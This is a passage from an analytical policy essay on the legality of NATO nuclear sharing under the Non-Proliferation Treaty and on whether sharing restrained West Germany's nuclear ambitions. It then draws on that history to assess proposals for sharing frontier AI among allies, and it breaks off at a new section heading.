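American officials knew they had little assurance from Moscow. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), a briefing paper from March 1967, includes the question of how Washington could be sure that the Soviet Union would not interpret the treaty differently. The suggested answer begins, "We can never be sure". Anna Hood's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) quotes a similar admission from April 1968, when Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the secretary of defence that the treaty did not explicitly sanction NATO's deployments, because Moscow had not been prepared to endorse them.

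Foster had warned Knappstein in January 1967 that publicity might endanger the treaty. According to Hood, an international lawyer at the University of Auckland, the American government deliberately held the interpretations back until the treaty had opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It released them eight days later, as the Senate took up the treaty. By then, 56 countries had signed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings, published as *Nonproliferation treaty* (1968), began on 10 July.

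### Applying the text to four practices

Lawyers interpret treaties by rules that governments wrote down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later agreements among the parties and later practice that shows agreement. If the meaning is still unclear, they may turn to the negotiating record. Hood applied these rules to each part of nuclear sharing.

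| Practice | Reading that allows it | Reading that forbids it | Hood's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting American bombs | To transfer a weapon is to hand over possession or control, and American forces keep both | To transfer a weapon is to move it from one place to another | Unclear |
| Training allied pilots | The crews practise but never control a weapon | The crews gain access to weapons, which may amount to possession | Unclear |
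| Joint planning | Allies give advice but cannot order or prevent a launch | A say in policy is a "restraining or directing influence", which is one dictionary meaning of control | Unclear |
| Wartime release to allied aircraft | The treaty no longer applies | Nothing in the treaty suspends it in war | Forbidden |

Hood takes the competing meanings of "transfer" and "control" from a dictionary. She finds that the treaty's purpose does not decide between them, because the two sides also disagree about what proliferation is. On hosting, though, the wording of Article I favours NATO more than she acknowledges, because it forbids transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". When a bomb is moved from a US base to a vault in Germany under American guard, its location changes, but it is hard to name a recipient. Critics could answer that the host country is the recipient, though its forces cannot take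 the bomb out and use it.

Wartime release is much harder to reconcile with the treaty's text. The United States defined control as the ability to fire a weapon without the owner's decision, so one could argue that control stays in American hands if a Belgian crew receives a bomb on the president's order. But the crew would have the bomb itself, and Article I bans transferring weapons as well as control over them. American officials practically conceded this in April 1967, when they wrote that deployments involved no transfer until a decision to go to war. NATO's reading therefore depends on the treaty ceasing to apply once that decision is made.

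### The case for NATO's reading

NATO's best evidence on hosting and training is the drafting history. Latin American governments proposed a text that would have explicitly banned the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment" of nuclear weapons, but negotiators did not use it. The Soviet proposals were less strict and, according to Hood, left room for a nuclear power to station weapons in another country if it kept command and control of them. Moscow also dropped its proposed ban on giving other countries a right to participate in control. George Bunn, the disarmament agency's lawyer, mentioned this concession to Knappstein as an answer to Soviet complaints about a German veto.

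Countries that wanted a stricter treaty noticed the gap. After Washington and Moscow presented the joint text in August 1967, India complained that nobody seemed to have tried to address the stationing of nuclear weapons in other countries or the training of those countries' forces. Mauritius said in 1968 that the treaty did not prohibit storing or transporting nuclear weapons on the parties' territory. These statements are useful evidence of what the treaty allowed because both governments regarded the gap as a fault.

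Alberque makes a stronger claim, that the two powers deliberately wrote the text to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. He worked at NATO but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. A writer's national affiliation does not always predict the argument. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of the NPT* (2025), a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, attributes the prominence of nuclear weapons in NATO's defences to Soviet superiority in conventional forces, much as a NATO historian would.

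The argument from acquiescence is that silence can bind a state when the situation calls for an objection. Soviet negotiators had the American paper for fourteen months before the treaty opened for signature. They had heard Foster's warning about opposing it, and their government signed anyway. Roshchin's statement of May 1967 rules out the claim that Moscow agreed with the American interpretations, but it was a weak objection to nuclear sharing because he declined to say that the Americans were wrong and was mainly concerned with a future European state. Hood finds the evidence for acquiescence ambiguous, partly because Katzenbach did not expect Moscow to consider itself bound.

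NATO can also point to the 1975 Review Conference, the first of the meetings the parties hold every five years to examine how the treaty is working. They declared there that all of them had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II. The United States and the Soviet Union were both openly keeping nuclear weapons in allied countries at the time. Yugoslavia complained that the declaration hid profound disagreements, but did not block it.

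### The case against it

Even if Moscow did acquiesce, its silence could not bind the other countries that negotiated the treaty. Under the law as Hood describes it, the negotiating record counts only when it shows an understanding they all shared. She finds no sign that the full Geneva committee discussed the American interpretations. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat said that Sweden had signed the treaty without knowing about them, and that wartime access for non-nuclear countries went against its reasons for signing.

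The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1967), which American embassies delivered to governments outside the Geneva committee that August, explains both articles. It covers transfer, manufacture and peaceful nuclear explosions but does not mention deployments on allied territory, joint planning or war. It offers further explanation on request, but a government would have needed to know to ask about these subjects.

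A few governments outside NATO did know. Japan had heard Foster's account of the war exception in February 1967, and *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1968) shows that Australia had the American interpretations by March 1968. The next month, *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (Bailey, 1968) relayed from Ottawa to Australia a Canadian legal opinion citing the rule that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote the standard history of the treaty, says that Washington also informed "key delegations" in Geneva. But Japan and Australia were American allies, so their knowledge is weak evidence of what Sweden or the non-aligned countries had accepted.

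Hood also cites Czechoslovakia's delegate, who said in August 1967 that the articles left no loopholes. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish statement, because the delegate was praising a text that his country's most powerful ally had helped to write, and because India's more specific comment supports the opposite view.

Opponents can read the word "indirectly" more broadly than Meeker did. An ally with suitable aircraft, trained crews and agreed targets has everything it needs for a nuclear strike except the bomb and the order. Such preparations could amount to an indirect transfer of control. Article I also forbids helping a non-nuclear country to "otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or control over them, and training a crew to use a bomb it would receive in wartime looks like help of that kind. NATO answers that the crew cannot carry out a nuclear strike until the president decides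 to release the bomb. That answer works in peacetime, but it makes the legality of the training depend partly on whether the wartime release would be lawful.

The war exception is the weakest part of NATO's reading. No clause suspends the treaty in a war. Article X lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it requires three months' notice. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, stated in its 2011 draft articles on treaties in wartime that an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. Hood concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty continues to apply in war and that releasing nuclear weapons to allied forces would break it.

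Hood's supporting evidence is more mixed. In 1985 the Review Conference agreed that strict observance of the two articles was central to "preventing under any circumstances the further proliferation of nuclear weapons". She reads this as agreement that the articles apply in war, though the phrase describes a shared aim and does not mention war. She also says the negotiating record supports her, but elsewhere she finds that the Geneva committee never discussed wartime transfers after it received the joint text.

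The exception is easier to defend in the narrower version that Foster gave Japan. Another of the Commission's draft articles entitles a country acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty that is incompatible with that defence. This supports the exception for an alliance already under attack, but gives less support to one that begins with a mere "decision to go to war", which NATO could make before any fighting began. In March 1967 West German officials had asked for "the outbreak of hostilities" instead, because they feared there might be no time for a declaration of war. The April paper kept the American wording.

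On this evidence, hosting and joint planning are probably lawful, wartime release is probably unlawful unless self-defence justifies it, and training is somewhere in between. Hood thinks the treaty's text cannot settle whether hosting, training or planning is lawful. She advises critics to turn to Article VI, which requires the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In her view, NATO members that had honoured that duty would have begun to give up nuclear sharing long ago. This argument does not depend on the secret history of 1967, but it applies at least as strongly to the nuclear powers' own arsenals. It also gives no clear date after which sharing became unlawful.

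### From non-aligned objections to Belarus

Only a few governments raised nuclear sharing at the early Review Conferences. In 1980 Morocco said it was hard not to see nuclear deployments in other countries as contrary to Article I. In 1985 Sri Lanka said that such deployments broke both articles, and Peru pointed out that some nuclear powers had declared that they intended to hand over control of the weapons in a war. Venezuela, by contrast, said in 1990 that the articles did not explicitly prohibit hosting the weapons if their owner kept control. In 1995 the Philippines challenged the Netherlands to say whether it was a nuclear-weapon state.

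The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries that belong to no major military alliance, later took up the objection. In 2005 it called on nuclear powers to refrain from nuclear sharing, and by 2022 it was calling the practice "a clear violation" of Articles I and II. Later practice can settle the meaning of a treaty only if it is "concordant, common and consistent", and after so many protests neither NATO nor its critics can claim that it is.

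Russia joined the critics as its relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine. At the 2015 Review Conference, its delegate called NATO's nuclear-sharing missions "a blatant violation" of Articles I and II. Hood's survey of the earlier conferences lists no such charge from Moscow, which had kept nuclear weapons in Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Russia repeated the accusation in 2022.

By then Belarus had prepared to host Russian weapons. On 27 February 2022 its voters approved a new constitution that removed a ban on nuclear weapons in the country. President Vladimir Putin announced on 25 March 2023 that Russia would deploy tactical nuclear weapons there, and Russian instructors began training Belarusian forces in April. Putin said on 16 June that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the transfers were complete.

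Putin defended the deployment by pointing to NATO. He said the Americans had based nuclear weapons in allied countries and trained allied pilots for decades, and that Russia and Belarus would "do the same" without violating their obligations. If hosting and training break the treaty, Russia is now breaking it too; otherwise, most of the charge Russia made in 2015 fails. Russia could still object to wartime release, but Putin did not make that distinction in his comparison.

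The deployment also caused difficulties for NATO members. At a preparatory meeting in August 2023, the Polish representative, Adam Bugajski, said that it breached Russia's commitments under the treaty, according to Spotlight Nepal's *Russia Objects To NATO Buildup At NPT Preparatory Meeting* (2023). His claim is hard to reconcile with the American answer of April 1967, which covered new deployments as well as old ones. The claim would be easier to defend if only arrangements older than the treaty were lawful, but that would also rule out American bombs in Poland.

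A political objection avoids this problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, 48 countries condemned the Belarus deployment at the 2025 preparatory meeting as part of Russia's "posture of strategic intimidation". The United States did not join them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) had condemned both the American and Russian deployments. If the countries involved did not end nuclear sharing, ICAN wanted the next Review Conference to vote on declaring it inadmissible.

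### The 2026 Review Conference

Both sides restated their positions before the conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. Mattelaer (2026), in a paper for a Brussels research centre, expected Russia and China to attack nuclear sharing and argued that the historical record and their own behaviour contradicted them. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, complained in March that France was extending joint nuclear missions to more countries, in addition to NATO's arrangements. *2026 NPT Review Conference*, from the Indian research institute MP-IDSA, describes China as supporting Russia's position on sharing. China had made a more cautious legal claim in 2022, when it called sharing "itself nuclear proliferation" and contrary to the treaty's purposes but did not explicitly accuse NATO of breaking Articles I and II.

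The allies stressed their commitment to the treaty in the *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026) of 21 April. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China* (2026), they argued that nuclear sharing was fully consistent with the treaty and began before it entered into force in 1970. Boris Ruge, a NATO assistant secretary general, told the conference on 30 April that the arrangements were older than the treaty and had been well known.

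That the arrangements are older than the treaty is useful evidence of what the American and Soviet negotiators had in mind, but the treaty contains no exemption for older practices. A government could also know that American weapons were in Europe without knowing about the war exception, and the Swedish diplomat said his government had not known about it.

At the conference, several countries criticised American deployments and possible new sharing arrangements. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that West European governments worked hard to defend their policies as compatible with the letter of the treaty. France's new offer of nuclear cooperation had widened the argument. ICAN (2026) accused Germany, Poland, Sweden and other countries of helping to normalise nuclear alliances. It said that such policies went against the treaty's spirit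 and "may even violate it in the future", without claiming a breach now.

Nuclear sharing was one of many disputes at the conference. European governments and Russia also clashed over the war in Ukraine and the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. According to the United Nations, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of an outcome document. On 22 May he announced that the parties could not agree. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) counts this as the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. The conference therefore ended without an agreed statement on Articles I and II, and Russian weapons remained in Belarus and American weapons in five NATO countries.

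## Whether nuclear sharing kept West Germany from building its own weapons

West Germany had shared access to American nuclear weapons and never built its own. Any lesson for AI depends on whether the sharing explains the restraint, which depends on how much Bonn wanted a bomb and what else held it back.

### How far Bonn wanted a bomb

West Germany came closest to a weapons project in its talks with France and Italy, which Lahti reconstructs from archives and memoirs. The talks began in the autumn of 1956, and France seems to have been the main driving force. In November 1957 Maurice Faure, a French state secretary, and Jacques Chaban-Delmas, the defence minister, proposed joint production of nuclear weapons and a shared plant for enriching uranium. Adenauer told Faure that West Germany would join but wanted no trouble with the White House. Adenauer's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss,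 said that Adenauer told him to go ahead with the plant and meant to pretend he knew nothing about it.

The three defence ministers formally agreed on joint arms production in April 1958. Strauss wanted the secret part of the agreement to mention military applications of nuclear energy rather than warheads. If it leaked, he could say they were planning nuclear propulsion and mobile reactors.

It is unclear what West Germany would have received. Strauss told American officials that the French would work on nuclear weapons and the Germans on tanks and anti-tank missiles, with common financing. The French later told Dirk Stikker, a former secretary general of NATO, that France had agreed to "earmark" some nuclear weapons for West Germany in return for money and technical help. De Gaulle stopped the project in the summer of 1958, and West Germany never started another.

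*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) traces Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons to a fear that American troops would leave. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer protested to Dulles, and wrote that autumn that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years at most. In October he moved Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the defence ministry. The timing fits Lanoszka's argument well, but it does not show that Adenauer would have turned down the French offer without the newspaper report.

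Bonn also had reasons to keep open the option of building a bomb without actually building one. In *The Long Shadow of the Past*, Schrafstetter describes the mere possibility of a West German bomb as leverage in negotiations with Moscow over reunification. She adds that the British and French nuclear programmes made West Germany look inferior, and that its leaders wanted a say in a war that would probably destroy their country. Lahti thinks bargaining power may have been Bonn's main goal, since it could gain more by threatening to build nuclear weapons than by building them.

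Adenauer was careful to preserve the threat of building nuclear weapons. When Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he still stood by the 1954 renunciation, he said yes, but added that it was legally valid only while circumstances remained unchanged. He claimed that Dulles had agreed. American officials looked into the claim in 1962 and could not confirm it.

Other West German politicians warned that unequal treatment would help extremists. Strauss predicted that "a new kind of Führer" might promise the country nuclear weapons and get them. The argument persuaded President Johnson, who told the British prime minister in December 1964 that some German teenager might become a "little Hitler" within a few years. Such warnings are poor evidence that West Germany planned to build a bomb, because they were also a good way to get concessions from Washington.

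In the autumn of 1964, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard suggested that Bonn and Washington might start the Multilateral Force (MLF) by themselves. His motive is harder to interpret. A two-country fleet would have spared Bonn the smaller allies' vetoes, which it disliked. But the United States would have kept its own veto, which West Germany had already accepted, so the suggestion looks more like an attempt to tie Washington to West Germany's defence than a step towards a national nuclear force. Lanoszka argues that Washington could not have struck a bilateral deal in any case, because doing so would have alienated France and antagonised the Soviet Union.

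### What West Germany received

By 1964 West Germany already had its two-key weapons, and in the early years it had more access to them than the formal rules suggest. According to American documents from 1962, which Lahti cites, some storage sites had a floodlit barbed-wire fence and one American soldier in a gatehouse, and the host country could have seized the warheads without much difficulty. Washington was by then tightening its control, after members of Congress visited the sites in 1960 and complained.

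The MLF was replaced by something much less tangible: McNamara's committee of defence ministers and, from December 1966, the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), where allies discuss nuclear plans. Nuti (2021), in *NATO's Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, writes that some allies at first thought consultation a poor substitute for a share in the weapons and said they would accept the group only in addition to such a share. When it became clear that nothing else was on offer, they accepted the group but insisted on permanent seats.

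Lanoszka calls the Nuclear Planning Group a defeat for Bonn because it could only discuss, not decide. Lahti considers the group more important because it gave West German ministers information and a part in planning. At the end of the 1960s, the United States also secretly granted Bonn a right to veto limited nuclear use in or from Germany, though Bonn still could not make the United States use nuclear weapons.

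### The case that sharing satisfied Bonn

Lahti thinks the American commitment was credible enough for Bonn to do without its own nuclear weapons. In her account, the alliance treaty, the American troops in Germany and joint military planning all supported that commitment, as did the two-key arrangements and the NPG. The last two also raised Bonn's status, which weakened one of the motives for a national force.

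Some statements by West German leaders fit the view that nuclear sharing kept the country from building its own weapons. Strauss told officials in Washington in March 1958 that his country would be "quite satisfied" if American warheads were available in an emergency. In July he told the West German parliament that Bonn did not need to control nuclear weapons, but that its forces had to be able to use them. After meeting Adenauer and Strauss in 1961, Kennedy reported that both thought a multilateral arrangement could meet their needs.

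The order of events gives less support to the view that sharing kept West Germany from building its own weapons. NATO adopted the stockpile system in December 1957 and the West German parliament approved the country's part in it in March 1958, yet Strauss signed the agreement with France and Italy a few weeks later. The prospect of American weapons had not ended his interest in French ones. De Gaulle ended the project for his own reasons. Strauss may have seen the French weapons as a backup in case the American ones were unavailable. If so, sharing reduced the demand for a bomb without removing it.

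The NPG did not settle the matter either. In April 1967, four months after NATO created it, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department background paper (Malin, 1967), traced all of Bonn's problems with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever without some progress towards reunification. A seat on the NPG could not address that reluctance. In January 1968 the chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, was still complaining to his defence council that the treaty was dangerously inflexible.

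The loss of the MLF is a rough test of whether West Germany needed a share in owning nuclear weapons. If it had, it would probably have looked for another way to get them after the United States abandoned the fleet. West Germany resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and bargained hard over its terms, but it did not start a weapons programme. This suggests that the MLF itself was not essential. It is weaker evidence about the two-key weapons, because West Germany kept those throughout.

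### The case that American threats did the work

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that protection alone is not enough and that the stronger country may also have to threaten to withdraw it. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, sets out the reasoning:

1. A threatened ally can never be sure that its protector will still be there in ten or twenty years, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb.
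2. More reassurance cannot remove this doubt. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb, and promise to stay if it does not.
3. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. West Germany did.

The theory explains why Bonn was interested in nuclear weapons even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States ever gave an ally. That interest is hard to explain by reassurance alone.

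The documents offer weaker evidence on whether the threats changed any decision. In September 1962 Kennedy explicitly threatened to "haul out" of Europe, but he said this to the British defence minister. The remark shows what Kennedy was willing to consider, but it doesn't establish what Adenauer's government heard.

Gerzhoy puts more weight on a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led Kiesinger's party in parliament. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the NPT and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and "might well be destroyed". Lanoszka objects that Bonn had already decided against a national force, so Rostow was threatening to punish something Bonn did not plan to do. He adds that Barzel left the threat out of his memorandum to Kiesinger, and that Kiesinger never signed the NPT.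 He also cites Lahti and Jonas Schneider for the view that Johnson's government had chosen patient persuasion over pressure. Schneider and Gerzhoy debated the case in *Correspondence* (2016).

Barzel could have passed on the warning in person, so the memorandum is not conclusive. But showing coercion requires a West German record in which a minister gives an American threat as the reason for changing course, and neither episode provides one.

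Washington did use its troops as a threat in a different dispute. It wanted Bonn to buy enough American weapons to offset the cost of keeping forces in Germany, and McNamara warned his West German counterpart that the forces' presence depended on these purchases. Lanoszka reports that Bonn paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due under the 1964 agreement in its first year, which he takes as a sign that the United States had little leverage. The comparison is limited, because Washington could tolerate late payments much more easily than a West German bomb.

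Lanoszka also points out that a threat to leave can backfire, since fear of being abandoned makes an ally want a bomb. Gerzhoy's answer is to pair the threat with assurances, but Miller asks how much assurance is enough. Miller notes that in Gerzhoy's own account, Johnson's decision to drop the MLF weakened American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. If that is right, sharing helped make coercion work, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

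There is better support for a milder version of the coercion argument, in which West German leaders knew their country depended on Washington, whether or not anyone threatened them. Egon Bahr, an adviser to the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wrote in 1968 that refusing the treaty would strain relations with "our protector, the United States" and leave West Germany isolated. Kiesinger said the next year that one could ultimately do nothing against a superpower.

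### The case that West Germany was never close

Krieger argues that West Germany did not seek an independent nuclear arsenal and could not have obtained one. He thinks the most it could have had was a force that the other NATO members agreed to.

US government reports from the time mostly support his view. In July 1962 the embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start a programme, alone or with France, though it thought some leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. According to the Wilson Center, an intelligence estimate of June 1963 found "no indications" of plans for an independent capability. The analysts added that large power reactors and plants to extract plutonium from their fuel would bring the country to the threshold of such a capability.

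The best evidence that West Germany was interested in building its own weapons comes from its civilian nuclear work. In 1960 the atomic ministry agreed to buy a heavy-water reactor that could produce plutonium as well as electricity, although commercial companies did not think the design was competitive. Lahti sees this decision as a hint of military interest, but warns that governments often get bad advice about such projects and back unprofitable reactors for non-military reasons.

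Krieger's claim is about an independent arsenal, so the French-Italian-German agreement does not contradict it. The agreement does count against any broader claim that Bonn had no interest in nuclear weapons. Lahti concludes from Adenauer's remarks that Adenauer would have liked to have them. Krieger and Lahti can both be right if Adenauer wanted weapons that his allies would tolerate and knew he could not get any others.

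If West Germany was never going to build weapons alone, something else must explain its long resistance to the NPT, and Lanoszka points to domestic politics. Strauss, by then finance minister, had threatened to resign and bring down the coalition if the government accepted the treaty. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed it on 28 November. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and the Soviet bloc treated a West German signature as one test of his sincerity. Richard Nixon's government mostly refrained from pressing Bonn, and one American document credited this "absence of pressure" with reducing West German resistance.

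On this evidence, nuclear sharing probably did less to restrain West Germany than is usually claimed. It did not end the one weapons project that Bonn joined or lead Bonn to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the years between, it plausibly made a national force look less necessary to a government that already had strong reasons not to build one. Lahti concedes that West Germany might never have developed national nuclear ambitions even without such close cooperation, though she thinks it would have wanted some kind of nuclear deterrent.

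### Why Britain and France built their own

Britain and France belonged to the same alliance as West Germany but built their own nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014) attributes this to doubts that the United States would defend Western Europe. West German leaders had the same doubts, so doubt alone cannot explain why only Britain and France built them.

Britain is the weaker counter-example because it tested its first bomb in 1952, five years before NATO agreed on the stockpile system. Sharing came too late to prevent a British force, but it did change what kind of force Britain had. London came to rely on American missiles, and it still needs American technical support to maintain its weapons. Lanoszka remarks that Harold Macmillan needed to preserve at least the fiction of an independent deterrent for electoral reasons, while de Gaulle wanted actual independence.

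France is a better test of whether nuclear sharing keeps a country from building its own weapons. It could have had two-key weapons on the same terms as West Germany, but it refused them unless it had primary control, and it later turned down Polaris missiles. Krieger writes that the Eisenhower administration offered nuclear sharing partly to keep Britain and France from becoming independent nuclear powers. The policy failed in that aim, since both countries became independent nuclear powers.

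The French case suggests that sharing has little to offer a government that wants to make the final decision itself, because the United States kept its veto. But France had advantages that West Germany lacked. It had made no promise like West Germany's of 1954, it already had a programme under way, and its neighbours did not regard a French bomb as a reason for war.

### What the statistical studies add

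Because there are so few cases in NATO, several political scientists have compared larger numbers of countries. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) looked separately at alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's soil. He found strong evidence that the stationed weapons reduce a country's motive to acquire its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that troops do.

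Bleek and Lorber are more positive about guarantees in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). They combined a statistical comparison with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In statistics, a significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small.

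American guarantees did not reliably keep countries from considering nuclear weapons. By Gerzhoy's count, which Miller cites, 12 of 27 countries under American protection (44 per cent) explored or pursued them during the Cold War. These included South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, although all three hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts five of the 14 American allies in NATO as having at least considered a bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. Most of these countries stopped well short of building one, and Britain and France were the only American allies in NATO that did.

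These counts cannot show whether guarantees cause or prevent proliferation. Countries usually get a guarantee because they face a dangerous enemy, which also makes them more likely to want a bomb. A simple comparison with countries that have no guarantee will therefore make guarantees look less effective than they are.

Studies of stationed weapons also have a selection problem, because nuclear powers chose the hosts. Fuhrmann and Sechser compiled data on deployments from 1945 to 2000 for *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014). They found that nuclear powers deployed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that the desire to prevent proliferation played little part. This makes it less likely that Reiter's result simply reflects how nuclear powers chose between likely and unlikely proliferators. But the hosts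 may also have been the allies that their protectors cared about most, in which case the result may reflect a strong commitment in general rather than the effect of the weapons.

Allies could also refuse shared weapons. Reiter points out that a threatened country may turn down foreign weapons for fear of being dragged into another country's war. France refused them because it wanted control, and the same wish for independence probably led it to build its own. In a data set, France appears as a country that had no shared weapons and built its own, which can make it look as if the first fact explains the second.

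Miller credits Gerzhoy with pointing out that many data sets leave out West Germany's nuclear ambitions entirely. If researchers counted the talks of 1957–58 as an attempt to get nuclear weapons, West Germany would become a case in which stationed weapons failed to prevent such an attempt. Just over twenty countries have ever hosted foreign nuclear weapons, so a few decisions like this about how to classify a country could change the result.

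Reiter's finding about troops seems to contradict Lanoszka, who thinks troops reassure allies more than nuclear weapons do, but the two may be measuring different things. Lanoszka's argument is mainly about what happens when an ally expects troops to leave, as Adenauer did in 1956, and a study of how many troops are present could easily miss that effect.

In a related study, summarised for LSE (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that public alliance pledges deter attacks and that stationing nuclear weapons abroad adds little deterrence. Together with Reiter's result, this suggests that the weapons may have done more to reassure the host than to deter the enemy. None of this work isolates the effect of the two-key arrangements or of a body like the NPG, so the statistics are stronger evidence for the effect of hosting American weapons than for the effect of sharing as West Germany knew it.

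### When sharing could replace a national force

Nuclear sharing seems to have had the best chance of keeping an ally from building its own weapons when it was offered early. In 1958 West Germany had an agreement with France and Italy but no warheads or enrichment plant of its own, whereas Britain and France had programmes with budgets, scientists and political supporters. After studying several countries, Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to deter an interest in nuclear weapons than to eliminate one that has become established.

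The ally also had to want something the United States was willing to give. West Germany mostly asked for protection, equal status and a voice in planning. The United States could provide much of the protection and some of the status and influence over planning. It could not satisfy de Gaulle without giving up its veto.

West Germany's alternatives were unusually bad. Once France had withdrawn, Bonn would have had to build nuclear weapons alone, break its 1954 promise and risk a hostile reaction from both Moscow and its own allies. A country with a willing partner might not have found the same American offer good enough.

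The United States protected West Germany with troops and a treaty as well as nuclear weapons. In 1956, the West German government quickly lost confidence in that protection when it thought the troops might leave, even though American nuclear weapons were already in Europe.

Finally, West Germany kept the means to build nuclear weapons if it later changed its mind. Lahti describes its civilian nuclear industry as an insurance policy in case American protection weakened, and the NPT allowed it to enrich uranium and extract plutonium under inspection. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years West German power stations would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

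## Proposals to share frontier AI with allies

Under most of the main proposals for sharing frontier AI, allies would supply money, data centres, electricity or industrial data. The proposals do not offer access in exchange for a promise by allies not to build their own models. Similarly, no single agreement gave West Germany access to American nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise not to build its own. The cost of building a frontier model would discourage national AI programmes more than any pledge would.

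### Belfield's US-led partnership

Belfield (2024) sets out the most detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under this plan, the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies would jointly build very large clusters of AI chips and train frontier models on them. The allies could include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

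People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is seriously flawed because frontier AI has much greater military value than CERN's research and the risk of theft is very high. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allies. The allies joined in three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got access. He also mentions Britain's nuclear submarines, which used American Polaris missiles and now use Trident.

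Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the project's decisions and notify or consult the other members, who could object or leave. He also considers giving every member a veto, holding simple majority votes, and weighting votes partly by money, as the International Monetary Fund does, but all three could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies, so the model weights would presumably stay there too. Companies would invest alongside governments and could profit from the models, but the United States would have the greatest access.

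In return for this limited role, allies would contribute money, talent, energy and their part of the chip supply chain. Belfield thinks they have some bargaining power because they could threaten to start their own project, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls such a project very much a second-best alternative, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

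Restraint would come mainly from the fourth of Belfield's five phases, in which the partners fold the remaining projects into the joint one, presumably including any member's national AI programme. He ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the feasibility ranking matters most to an ally deciding whether to wait for such a project.

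Allies would in effect be paying for something like the Multilateral Force (MLF) but getting something like the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). Each MLF member would have had a veto over firing, while allies would have no comparable veto under Belfield's proposal. Belfield draws the parallels with the F-35 and the British submarines, but the comparison with the MLF and NPG is an inference from the nuclear history.

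### The European strategy of September 2026

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) approaches the problem from the buyer's side. A group of experts wrote it between May and September 2026. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior council, whose members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

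A central theme is guaranteed access to frontier AI, which Europe could buy from foreign suppliers or secure by developing its own models. The strategy covers both options but concentrates on buying, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) reports the strategy's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years.

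Foreign companies would therefore still own most of the frontier models that Europe used. These companies and their governments would decide who could use the models, and Europe would try to deter them from refusing it access. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one…*, the strategy sets a target of 15 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5 per cent. It also recommends that a group of willing EU countries exploit Europe's chokepoints in the supply chain, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines chipmakers need.

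The strategy prioritizes access to foreign models because of cost, but it does not renounce a European frontier model. Cost is a much weaker restraint than a promise, because costs can fall and a bad experience with a supplier can make a government willing to pay more.

### Leicht's "Alliance Engine"

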